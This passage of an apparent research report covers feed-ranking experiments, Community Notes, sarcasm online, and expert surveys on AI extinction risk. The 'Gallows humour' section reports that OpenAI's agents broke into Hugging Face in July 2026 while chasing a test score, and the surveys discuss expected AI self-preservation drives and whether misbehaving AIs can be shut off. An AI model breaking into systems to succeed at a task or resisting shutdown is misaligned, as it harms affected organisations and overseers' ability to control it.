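For several years, the best-known experiments on feeds found no effect on users' political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The change lowered engagement and considerably altered the political content people saw, but it had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources found no effect on attitudes either. These were large studies of real users, and their results count against the claim that ranking alone made Americans hate each other.

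Later work limits what we can conclude from the null results. A chronological feed may still be full of hostile posts, because it sorts only by time. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the hostile posts directly and found an effect. Milli and colleagues point out that the Meta experiments also couldn't measure how ranking changes what people choose to write, since people were still writing for an audience with ranked feeds.

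For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to either the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They ran the experiment in the summer of 2023 and published it in February 2026. About a quarter of the users had used the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching ranking on as well as off.

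Switching the ranked feed on raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved people's opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. Switching it off did not move opinions back. Neither switch affected affective polarization or party loyalty. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after ranking was turned off. If so, the Meta studies may have turned ranking off after it had already changed whom people followed. But people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from those who don't in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

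In their comparison of the two feeds, posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organizations' posts appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed, and political activists' posts appeared 27% more often. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a modelling study, estimates that chronological feeds would spread users' engagement more evenly across the accounts they already follow. It also estimates that total engagement would fall on average but rise in about a third of months.

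### Bridging: notes that both sides rate well

Bridging-based ranking ranks posts or notes higher when people who usually disagree with each other rate them well. The best-known example is Community Notes, the system X uses to attach corrections to misleading posts. Volunteers propose a note, and other volunteers rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The public sees the note only if it scores high enough. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) explains that many favourable ratings aren't enough, because the note also needs good ratings that the raters' partisan leanings don't predict.

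The system does this by splitting each rating into parts:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's slant)

Suppose a post on X says that a new paper found no deception in AI models, but the paper did find deception in one of its tests. Ninety raters who worry about AI risk (position +1) and ten sceptics (position −1) rate three possible notes, with "helpful" counting as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The baseline is 0.3, no rater is unusually generous, and the system publishes notes with a helpfulness of at least 0.4. These numbers are invented.

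| Note | Worried raters' average | Sceptics' average | Average of all 100 | Slant | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the author takes industry money | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Quotes the result and describes the test | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Quotes the result and adds, correctly, that it refutes a popular sceptical claim | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

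For the first note, 0.3 + helpfulness + slant must equal 1, and 0.3 + helpfulness − slant must equal 0, so its slant is 0.5 and its helpfulness is 0.2. The note has the highest average rating, but by the system's calculation most of its popularity comes from the large number of worried raters. Only the second note gets published. The real system must also estimate each rater's position from past ratings. Real notes often score like the first one. Among notes that leading contributors wrote in response to readers' requests, *Request a Note* (2025) found an average helpfulness of 0.23 and an average slant, ignoring direction, of 0.42.

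Notes that succeed do so a median of 6.2 hours after they are written, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), though some take far longer, which raises the mean to 21.7 hours. These figures exclude the time before anyone writes a note, which *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found was a median of 10.4 hours for the first note on misleading posts about health. A study of 237,180 posts with notes, quoted in Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts that receive* (2026), concluded that notes reduce a post's spread once they appear but often arrive after its most viral stage.

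Only about 11.5% of notes proposed on X's Community Notes ever reach the public, according to research cited in *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026). A review of the system's first four years, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never had one rated helpful. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the media watchdog NewsGuard checked 189 X posts that spread false claims about the US midterm elections and found no note on 176. Election claims are hard for a system that needs agreement between parties, so the share of false posts without a note may be lower on other subjects.

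The evidence on accuracy is less direct. *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) summarizes work reporting that notes citing neutral, high-quality sources get higher ratings, which suggests that raters care about more than their own side. But the system measures agreement, so a note can fail even if everything in it is true, as the third note in the example does. The four-year review reports that, in practice, the more polarizing the subject, the less likely an accurate note is to be rated helpful. It also reports that published notes raise moral outrage in replies by 16%.

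Bridging could fail in a different way on AI risk. X infers raters' positions mostly from how they rate notes on party politics. If Democrats and Republicans who fear AI both praise a misleading note about a sceptic, the system may count this as agreement across a divide, even though all of these raters are on the same side of the dispute about AI risk. A version for AI research would have to infer positions from ratings of claims about AI, and a few dozen specialists might not provide enough ratings.

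Community Notes has one feature that helps corrections reach the people who saw the error. X notifies users who liked, reposted or replied to a post if it later receives a note, and in July 2026 Musk said they would also get a direct message. But in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people in the control groups liked only about 5% of the posts they saw and reposted fewer than 1%. If a misleading post about AI drew similar reactions, more than nine in ten of the people who saw it would not be notified.

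### From party politics to technical claims

None of these experiments applied any of the five tests. How people feel about an opposing party is very different from how well they can answer its arguments. Add News, for example, filled up to 15% of people's feeds with news and made them less polarized, but they knew no more about the news than the control group. A ranker might likewise make two camps of AI researchers friendlier without helping either understand the other. It could also improve their debate without making them friendlier, since researchers who dislike each other can still find the errors in each other's papers.

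The findings about which posts a ranking selects are the most likely to apply to debate about AI risk. X ranks threads on AI risk with the same system it uses for threads on immigration, and it has no special category for experts. If readers of AI threads also reply more often to angry posts, a ranking that rewards replies will favour anger there too. The finding that ranked posts were more partisan is the nearest available evidence for the earlier example of 1,000 experts, in which the feed overrepresents extreme estimates, but it concerns left-right politics. A feed could promote partisan posts about regulation without changing the range of p(doom) estimates that readers see, and none of these studies measured that range.

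The lasting effect on whom people follow probably applies to experts too. A safety researcher who followed several combative accounts because X recommended them would still see their posts after switching to a chronological feed. Switching may therefore help less than expected unless she also reviews the accounts she follows.

It is harder to say whether hostile posts would turn AI experts against each other. That depends on how much the people who worry about extinction and the people who dismiss it have come to resemble political parties, with loyal members who treat an attack on one as an attack on all. A specialist who has met her critics at conferences has evidence about them beyond what appears in her feed. She may also have more of her reputation at stake in the dispute than a voter has in an election. Hostile posts could well affect experts in the same direction, but there is no basis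 for assuming that the effect would be about two degrees.

The conservative shift that Gauthier and colleagues found is the least transferable result, because it depended on what was on X in 2023 and on who was ready to believe it. But it shows that a feed can change opinions on particular questions without changing loyalties and dislikes. A study that measured only how experts felt about the other camp could miss a change in their beliefs about AI.

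### An experiment on expert debate

A better study would record what the experts see, what they write and how well they understand each other. At the start, each participant would estimate the probability of a defined catastrophe by a fixed date, name the evidence that would most change their estimate, and summarize the strongest opposing argument. People who hold the opposing view would grade the summaries without knowing who wrote them. After some months with differently ranked feeds, everyone would do this again. The researchers could then see whether the summaries had improved, whether opponents had come to name the same evidence, and whether anyone had changed their estimate and cited an argument they had read as a reason.

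The extension would also have to log individual posts, so that researchers could check whether participants who saw a misreading of a paper later saw the correction. Independent specialists would judge what counted as an error. They would also rate whether participants' posts made claims precise enough to be proved wrong and whether their replies addressed the arguments they were answering.

The biggest obstacle to running such an experiment on experts is that there are so few of them. The experiment that moved hostile posts down had 727 participants and a margin of error of about 2 degrees. With 100 participants and the same variation between them, the margin would be about 5.3 degrees, so an effect as large as the one Piccardi and colleagues found would be indistinguishable from random variation. Giving each expert both rankings in turn would help, since it compares people with themselves.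 But if the first ranking changes whom they follow, its effects will carry over into the second.

Experts also read one another, so if half of a small field gets a calmer feed and writes calmer posts, the other half will read those posts, and the difference between the groups will shrink even though the ranker works. In *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, a practical guide to the method, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) say that extensions can't be used for experiments that need to change the experience of whole networks together. A platform could run such an experiment, for example by changing the ranking for entire clusters of accounts that follow each other.

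Researchers could run an experiment without a platform's help by randomizing separately for each claim instead of once for each person. Each time specialists confirmed an error in a widely read post about AI risk, the extension would show the correction to a random half of the participants who had seen the error. A week later, both halves would take a short quiz about the claim. A hundred experts and fifty errors could yield up to 5,000 observations, although repeated answers from one person are less informative than answers from different people. This would test how well corrections work once people see them, but it would mean withholding some corrections from people who needed them until the quiz was over.

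## Jokes and seriousness: experiments and cases

Readers of a social media feed can mistake a joke for a claim, or a sincere warning for a joke, and so form a false belief even when nobody has posted an error. Both happen in arguments about AI risk. Psychologists have tested how well people tell sarcasm from sincerity in writing, and found that they are bad at it but think they are good at it.

### Sarcasm in emails and tweets

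*Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger and colleagues, 2005) reports the best-known experiments. In one of the five, students sent a partner short statements on everyday topics, some serious and some sarcastic, either by email or as a voice recording. The partner had to say which were which. Senders predicted that their partners would get 78% right in either format. Partners who heard the statements got 73% right, but those who read them got 56% (guessing would have given 50%). Kruger and colleagues attribute the senders' overconfidence about email to egocentrism, since a writer who means to be sarcastic "hears" the sarcasm while typing and finds it hard to imagine a reader who doesn't.

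Readers are overconfident too. The Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking* describes work by Monica Riordan and Lauren Trichtinger, who had people write emails meant to evoke a particular emotion and send them to friends and strangers. Recipients were highly confident that they had read the emotion correctly, especially when a friend had written the email, but their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

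Students writing on request in a laboratory may be worse at sarcasm than people who post for fun. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) instead used tweets that people had already posted. Twitter users each supplied one sarcastic tweet and three sincere ones, so the label came from the person who wrote the tweet. Three outside readers then judged each of 459 tweets, and the majority decided. The readers missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets, or 30%. They also saw sarcasm in 50 of the 372 sincere tweets, so 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic were sincere. Overall they were right about 83% of the time, compared with 81% for someone who took every tweet as sincere.

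Mistaking sincere posts for sarcasm may matter more for AI risk than missing sarcasm. About a fifth of those tweets were sarcastic. Suppose that only 5% of posts about AI risk are sarcastic, and that readers make errors at the same rates. Out of 1,000 posts, readers would recognise 35 of the 50 sarcastic ones and mistake about 128 of the 950 sincere ones for sarcasm. More than three-quarters of the posts they took for sarcasm would be sincere. Real readers probably expect less sarcasm where there is less of it, which would lower that share.

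The readers in this study were also paid strangers, and people who have followed a researcher for years should understand her jokes better. But Oprea and Magdy chose readers who shared a gender and a country, to reduce cultural differences. They cite an earlier study in which Indian and American readers disagreed about sarcasm more than readers of the same nationality did. A post about AI can have readers in San Francisco, London and Beijing, who differ more in culture than the readers in this study.

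### Poe's law

In 2005 Nathan Poe, a commenter on a Christian web forum, observed that without a winking smiley or another obvious sign of humour, someone will mistake any parody of a creationist for the real thing. People now call this Poe's law and apply it to any extreme view. It is mostly a remark about large audiences. If one reader in a thousand misses the joke, a post with 200,000 readers will mislead 200 of them.

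Poe's law depends on there being sincere people whose views sound like parody. There are many in the AI risk debate, where respected researchers seriously say that software may kill everyone within ten years, a claim that is hard to exaggerate.

Context collapse removes the signs that help people recognize a joke. In a lab's canteen, a listener can hear the speaker's tone and see her face, and probably already knows what she thinks about AI. A stranger who sees a repost has only the words. Oprea and Magdy re-examined an older collection of tweets, some of which had carried tags such as #sarcasm. After researchers removed the tags, readers classed 58% of the previously tagged tweets as not sarcastic. Some of these may have been sincere remarks about sarcasm ("#sarcasm annoys me!" is one of the paper's examples), so the share of sarcastic tweets that readers missed is probably lower.

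Writers can add a sign that they are joking. When Dominic Thompson and Ruth Filik asked people to make the sarcasm in a text message clear, many added a winking or tongue-out face, according to the Association for Psychological Science. This shows how writers mark sarcasm, but not how often readers then understand it. Experts may avoid such marks because explaining a joke spoils it.

Sincere speakers have the opposite problem and need to make clear that they are not joking, which an engineer warning that a bridge might fall down would not have to do. In his resignation thread, Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill us all. Fortune (2026) quotes Hubinger agreeing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

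### Jokes that carry an argument

Oprea and Magdy had the writer of each sarcastic tweet explain the sarcasm and rewrite the tweet without it, and they discarded tweets whose explanations made no sense. Asking for the same explanation and rewrite is useful with jokes about AI risk, because some contain an argument that is just as good in plain words.

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a spoof paper that Ben Garfinkel and colleagues released in 2017, argues that no machine will ever be larger than a human. Alexander retells its reasoning in his letter to Pinker. Size isn't a single quantity, since some people are tall and thin and others short and fat. A snake can be dozens of feet long but only a few inches tall, and a bubble has a large surface with almost nothing inside. By this reasoning, it is naive to talk of machines becoming "bigger" than people, because they can only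 extend further in some directions and less far in others.

The joke's target is a common argument against superintelligence, that intelligence consists of many different skills and so a machine can't simply have more of it than we do. The method is *reductio ad absurdum*, showing that the same reasoning would also prove something absurd. Alexander himself explains the point plainly. Words like "big" are vague in close cases, such as a short fat person beside a tall thin one, but clear in extreme cases, such as a cruise ship beside a human. "Intelligent" could work the same way.

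The spoof's argument still holds when stated seriously, and it defeats the claim that greater-than-human intelligence makes no sense. But it does not show that anyone will build such a thing. A cruise ship exceeds a person in length, height, width and weight, while today's AI systems beat people at some tasks and lose at others, as Alexander acknowledges. He expects continued progress to make them better than people even at the tasks they do worst, and he cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. That evidence is relevant, though it covers only abilities that have benchmarks. The spoof includes none of this, so it does not justify concluding that superintelligence is coming.

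Hinton used the same method against Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, in one of their many public disagreements in the autumn of 2023. LeCun favoured releasing powerful AI models openly. Hinton replied on X by sarcastically proposing to open-source nuclear weapons too, to make them safer, because the good guys would always have bigger ones than the bad guys.

Hinton is responding to the claim that open release makes a dangerous technology safer because well-meaning users will outnumber or overpower the others. He argues that if this were true of dangerous technologies in general, it would be true of nuclear weapons. It obviously isn't, so anyone who makes the claim about AI must explain what makes AI different.

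A supporter of open models can accept all of this and still argue that models differ from bombs. Publishing a model lets thousands of people find its flaws and build defences with it, whereas a second bomb doesn't stop the first. Most uses of a language model are also harmless. Hinton's supporters could reply that a model that helps someone make a pathogen is much more like the bomb, because releasing a vaccine takes far longer than releasing a virus. The two sides disagree about whether wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. The joke raises that question in two sentences, but it also favours one answer by comparing AI to a technology that nearly everyone agrees should not be widely available.

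Online readers can mistake a joke for a sincere opinion (Poe's law), but this is fairly unlikely when they know that its author couldn't mean it. It did little harm in this case because Hinton had left Google that spring to warn about AI, and hardly anyone could believe that he wanted to publish bomb designs.

### p(doom) as banter

*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) reports that after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the 2023 extinction statement, asking people for their p(doom) became almost common in Silicon Valley and even outside it. Lina Khan, the former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave hers as 15%.

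As small talk, the question works like asking which football team someone supports. The answer shows which camp the speaker is in, and knowing what the question means marks both people as insiders. An answer of 15% is enough to convey "worried, but not despairing".

P(doom) does much worse as an estimate, because people usually don't specify the event or the date. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some speakers count the collapse of civilization as doom. Someone might believe there is a 4% chance of extinction by 2040 and a 15% chance of extinction or collapse by 2100, and could honestly give either number when asked "What's your p(doom)?" A listener who hears 4% from her and 15% from a colleague with identical beliefs will think the two disagree.

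A p(doom) estimate can be restated as a plain claim only if the speaker can specify the event and the date. A speaker who can't is only expressing how worried they are. That is still information, but the percentage makes it look more exact than it is.

The habit of quoting extinction odds casually reached a much larger audience in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic after millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely calculate the risk of human extinction, and put it at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more. The newcomers couldn't know how loosely people had been using these numbers. But they were right that many of those people meant them, and if anything, the joking had made insiders sound calmer than they were.

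### Laughing off a warning

Others in the industry found the warnings funny. For a BBC report relayed by the Albanian news site Mesazhi, journalists spoke to people who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind. Some reactions to the warnings were "Lol" and "Haaaaaa".

"Lol" cannot be restated as an argument, so nobody can refute it, and the person who wrote it has not committed to anything. Readers learn that someone who has worked on AI finds the idea of extinction laughable, which is weak evidence if they trust that person's judgement but doesn't help them find out why the person disagrees.

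The sceptics in the report argued that claims about extinction rest on very hypothetical scenarios, without concrete evidence. A former OpenAI employee who knew Coxon found the new alarm exaggerated because it lacked details. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, argued that there is no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to human deaths. That is probably true, but it doesn't contradict Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction at more than 10%, because extinction can be much too likely without being inevitable.

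Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind before founding a safety research company, gave the BBC a different explanation for the laughter. He said that people in AI have discussed these ideas for many years and did not wake up last week thinking that AI would kill everyone. If he is right, some of those who laughed may have believed the danger was real and been amused by the public's surprise. "Lol" can express either that amusement or contempt, and a stranger will probably read it as contempt.

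The computer scientist Andrew Ng dismissed fears of killer AI more skilfully in 2015, when he compared them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind, cited this comparison in an interview for NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) as a reminder that famous people can be wrong.

Ng's line does contain an argument, which is that the problem is so far away that work on it now would be wasted. This was reasonable for the AI of 2015, but it relies on two unstated premises. The first is that the danger is distant, yet NDTV reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence within two to three years. The second is that there will be plenty of time to prepare once the danger is visible. That would be true of overpopulation on Mars, which would develop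 over generations and show up in censuses. Turner's reply that fame doesn't make someone right is true, but it addresses neither premise.

### Posts that their authors can take back

A joke also lets someone make a claim and see how people react before deciding whether they meant it. In September 2023 Altman wrote in a Reddit comment that OpenAI had internally achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). After the comment drew attention, he edited it to say that he was joking and wouldn't announce such a thing on Reddit. News sites reported both the claim and the retraction.

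OpenAI's stated purpose is to build AGI, so this claim, unlike Hinton's proposal, could well have been serious, and readers weren't foolish to believe it.

In January 2025 Altman posted a six-word story on X: "near the singularity; unclear which side." (The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to follow.) He then said it could be about the idea that we live in a simulation, or about the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment in AI's takeoff happens. The second reading suggests that the takeoff may already have begun, which would be a striking claim from the head of an AI company. But he hadn't quite made that claim, so nobody could ask him for evidence. Later that month he complained that Twitter hype was out of control, said that OpenAI had not built AGI, and told people to cut their expectations a hundredfold.

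Staff do this as well. The same month, Stephen McAleer, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he missed doing AI research back when they didn't know how to create superintelligence. The remark reads as a wistful joke, but it implies that they now do know how. If he had said so directly, it would have been among the most important announcements in the history of the field, and readers would have demanded proof. Because he said it as a joke, excited and frightened readers could repeat the claim while sceptics had very little to check.

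The posts don't show whether Altman or McAleer was testing a reaction, advertising or just having fun. They may also have thought the joke was obvious. In an experiment by Adam Galinsky and colleagues, described by the Association for Psychological Science, 42 students imagined emailing "marvelous, just marvelous" to the person who had recommended a terrible restaurant. Students who had first written about a time when they had power over others were more likely to assume that the recipient would notice the sarcasm. The sample was small, and briefly recalling power is very different from running a company like OpenAI. If the result holds for executives, those whose jokes can move markets are more likely than most people to overestimate how clear their jokes are.

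### Gallows humour

Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, briefly had a document on its site addressed to AI agents. According to Mesazhi, it told them to get their high score somewhere else because there was no need to hack Hugging Face.

The joke looks like an attempt to relieve the tension after a frightening event, though it was also good publicity. Taken literally, it is right about the motive, because the agents were trying to succeed in a test and had no grudge against the company. But it is hopeless as a safety measure, since an agent that finds a break-in useful has a reason to ignore a polite request. Unusually for a joke, some of its intended readers are machines that might take it as an instruction. Even the people who wrote it may not have known how serious they were.

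The relief a joke brings can help people think. A researcher who spends every day on ways humanity might end probably needs to laugh about it to keep doing the work, and a frightened audience may listen to a joke when it would turn away from a lecture. But that relief can also make people used to something that ought to alarm them. Jain's remark about how old these ideas are fits either possibility. An experiment could separate the two by giving safety researchers the same incident report with and without a joke at the top and measuring how long they then spent on the details, but no one seems to have run one.

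### Is the humour worth it?

The best case for jokes is that they make a good argument short and memorable. The spoof paper was nine years old when Alexander used it against Pinker, and few serious papers on the definition of intelligence get that much use in a public dispute. A joke also lets a junior researcher point out a hole in a famous person's reasoning without writing a formal reply that would probably go unread. Some jokes are also more candid than the polite alternative. When Alexander says he proposed a debate because the law forbids him to challenge Pinker to a duel, he makes it clear to Pinker that he is angry.

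But jokes also hide premises, which are awkward to expose in public. Anyone who had answered Hinton with three paragraphs on the differences between software and warheads would have looked humourless, even if the paragraphs were right. Deniable jokes are worse. People who make them deliberately fail the first of the five tests, because a claim they can withdraw at any moment is never precise enough to be wrong. Such jokes also reduce trust. After several false alarms about AGI from OpenAI's own staff, readers had good reason to ignore the next odd post, even one that was a real warning.

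On balance, jokes that take an argument to an absurd conclusion seem worth having, but hints that the writer can later deny do not. The experiments on sarcasm support only part of that judgement. They show that strangers often misread tone, but they used everyday messages about restaurants and diets, and the readers weren't specialists. AI researchers who know one another's positions might misread far fewer posts, or they might be overconfident and misread just as many. The experiments also didn't test whether readers who get a joke understand its argument. For example, someone can laugh at the idea of open-source warheads without being able to say what it implies about open models.

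A writer can guard against this by putting the plain version next to the joke, as Alexander does when he follows the spoof with the sentence about the cruise ship. That works in a long letter, where both are on the same page. On X, a writer who adds the explanation in a second post can't be sure that people who share the first will also share the second.

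## Surveys and text analyses: what experts dispute and what online talk shows

The most visible social media posts by experts may not reflect what experts as a group think. Surveys that AI researchers answer in private offer a way to check. They show how worried researchers are, and some also show what they disagree about.

### How far apart the estimates are

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed answers from 1,580 people.

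The most quoted question is how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. The median alone hides wide disagreement. Across three versions of the question, 49% of researchers put the risk below 10%, 25% put it from 10% to just under 25%, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

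Nine in ten of the people invited didn't reply, and nobody knows whether they were more or less worried than those who did. If they were half as likely as respondents to give a figure of at least 10%, the share among everyone invited would be 28% instead of 51%. Self-selection can make a very large difference. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience at the Harvard book talk answered nearly the same question before the talk began, and their mean was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023.

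Collections of interviews can also be unrepresentative. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with 12 current and former staff of leading AI companies, one of whom put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative. The AI Impacts sample, by contrast, probably underrepresents staff of the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. Its answers also predate the incidents of summer 2026.

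Answers can depend heavily on wording. The same researchers gave 2042 as the median date by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. If forecasts of machine ability vary this much with the question, there is reason to be cautious about a single p(doom) figure too.

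Two surveys can also give the same probability for very different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts in a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adds safeguards. In that study, catastrophic harm means more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Humanity would recover from a $100 billion loss, so this estimate doesn't confirm AI Impacts' 10%.

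### Tools and agents

Readers can infer little about an expert's reasoning from a probability alone. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most people on the mailing list had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The list also included about 100 doctoral students, and most of the safety researchers who answered came from the Cambridge fellowship in AI safety where Field ran the project. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field had drawn from earlier interviews with AI experts, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows five of the statements, with each group's average rating.

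| Statement (shortened) | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
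| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two. Field describes this cluster as the view that AI is a controllable tool. The opposite cluster, made up of the last two statements, is the view that AI is an uncontrollable agent.

The averages suggest that safety researchers differ from their colleagues more about whether people can control AIs than about what drives AIs will have. They are only slightly more inclined to expect self-preservation drives, but far less inclined to think that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. An academic might accept that an advanced AI would try to keep running and still expect someone to be able to turn it off. But the sample of safety researchers is tiny, apparently only seven people, since all nine of their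 averages are whole numbers of sevenths (1.29 is 9/7, for example).

Respondents also reported how well they knew some terms from AI safety. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The gap was wider for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that term, 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

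Field infers that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. That could be true of some respondents, but worry could equally lead people to read about safety. The handful of safety researchers alone might also produce much of the correlation. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on the 0-to-4 familiarity scale, and familiarity made no difference among the rest, the correlation across the whole sample would still be about −0.16, given a typical spread of scores.

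In a small experiment within the survey, each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that left out existential risk. Respondents then rated the statements again, and Field found no clear effect of any passage. Five minutes of reading is a weak test of whether people would change their minds if they knew the literature, and only 87 respondents completed this part. Still, the result does not support the idea that skeptics would be persuaded if someone explained the concepts to them. Many respondents may also know the idea without knowing its name, since 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge.

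### Where the arguments diverge

Well-known experts have heard each other's arguments for years, so lack of familiarity can't explain their disputes. *Why They Disagree*, by three business-school researchers, looks at what such people say in interviews. The September 2026 version covers nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose interviews typically last two to three hours.

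The researchers used three language models at every stage. Two worked separately, and a third compared their results and made the final decision. The models first summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then broke the summary into conclusions and supporting premises. They sorted the premises into five types: statements of present or past fact, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, value judgements and definitions. They also added premises that an argument needed but the guest hadn't stated. About three-quarters of the 1,943 conclusions depended on at least one of these added premises.

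After the researchers paired optimists with pessimists on each topic, the models checked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. If not, the models looked for incompatible claims in the two arguments and classified each disagreement by type. A disagreement counted as a root if it would remain after the speakers settled the others.

| | Extinction | Jobs | Human relationships |
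|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic / pessimistic conclusions | 87 / 106 | 66 / 36 | 36 / 29 |
| Pairs compared | 9,182 | 2,358 | 1,030 |
| Pairs whose conclusions conflict | 82.0% | 36.9% | 25.7% |
| Divergences (roots) | 19,499 (12,761) | 1,581 (1,187) | 444 (361) |
| Roots about cause and effect | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Roots about forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Roots about facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |

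When the guests debated extinction, they talked about facts a lot but disagreed about them less. Facts made up 38.6% of the premises but only 19.0% of the root divergences, while forecasts made up 10.7% of the premises and 25.7% of the root divergences. Value judgements made up 11.1% of the root divergences, so most of the dispute wasn't about whether extinction would be bad. In the debate about relationships, value judgements made up about a third of the divergences, but that part of the study is too small to rule out chance.

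Field notes that Yann LeCun considers the chance of an AI catastrophe effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99%. On the podcast, LeCun argued that the risks are overstated and that people can manage them as AI develops step by step. He said that if an AI tries to manipulate someone, that person's own AI assistant will block it like a spam filter. He also argued that new technologies have always led to countermeasures, and that breakthroughs in AI will spread too fast for anyone to gain a lasting advantage.

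Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligent AI to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, while the system rewrote itself and dealt with hostile people. Engineers can recover from an ordinary security failure, he added, but no one could recover from extinction.

The analysis finds three root disagreements between them: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a large number of good AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether we can learn anything from the history of countermeasures about dangers that allow no recovery. Four other disagreements depend on the first.

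The first divergence looks like a crux for LeCun, because his countermeasures would take time to develop, but it isn't one for Yampolskiy. Even if AI improved slowly, Yampolskiy could still say that no one can keep complex software free of bugs for a hundred years. Evidence about the speed of progress might therefore change LeCun's view without changing Yampolskiy's.

Their conclusions may also conflict less than the analysis suggests. LeCun could grant that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee and still call the danger manageable, just as airlines can't guarantee that a plane will never crash but manage the risk well enough for most people to fly. The two would then have to discuss how much risk is acceptable when a failure is final, which is partly a question of values and isn't among the three roots. Even a 0.1% chance of extinction each year comes to about 9.5% over a century.

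The totals have other weaknesses. The guests are people whom one host chose to interview, and some are better known for business or science in general than for AI. The pairing ignores dates, so a guest who said in 2019 that superintelligence was far off can be paired with one who spoke in 2026. The 9,182 pairs on extinction come from only 193 conclusions, and a talkative guest can influence thousands of pairs, though the margins of error allow for this overlap. Two reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which suggests the extraction is reliable. Sorting the divergences takes more judgement. For example, the question of whether the history of countermeasures applies to extinction is labelled factual but could easily be labelled causal.

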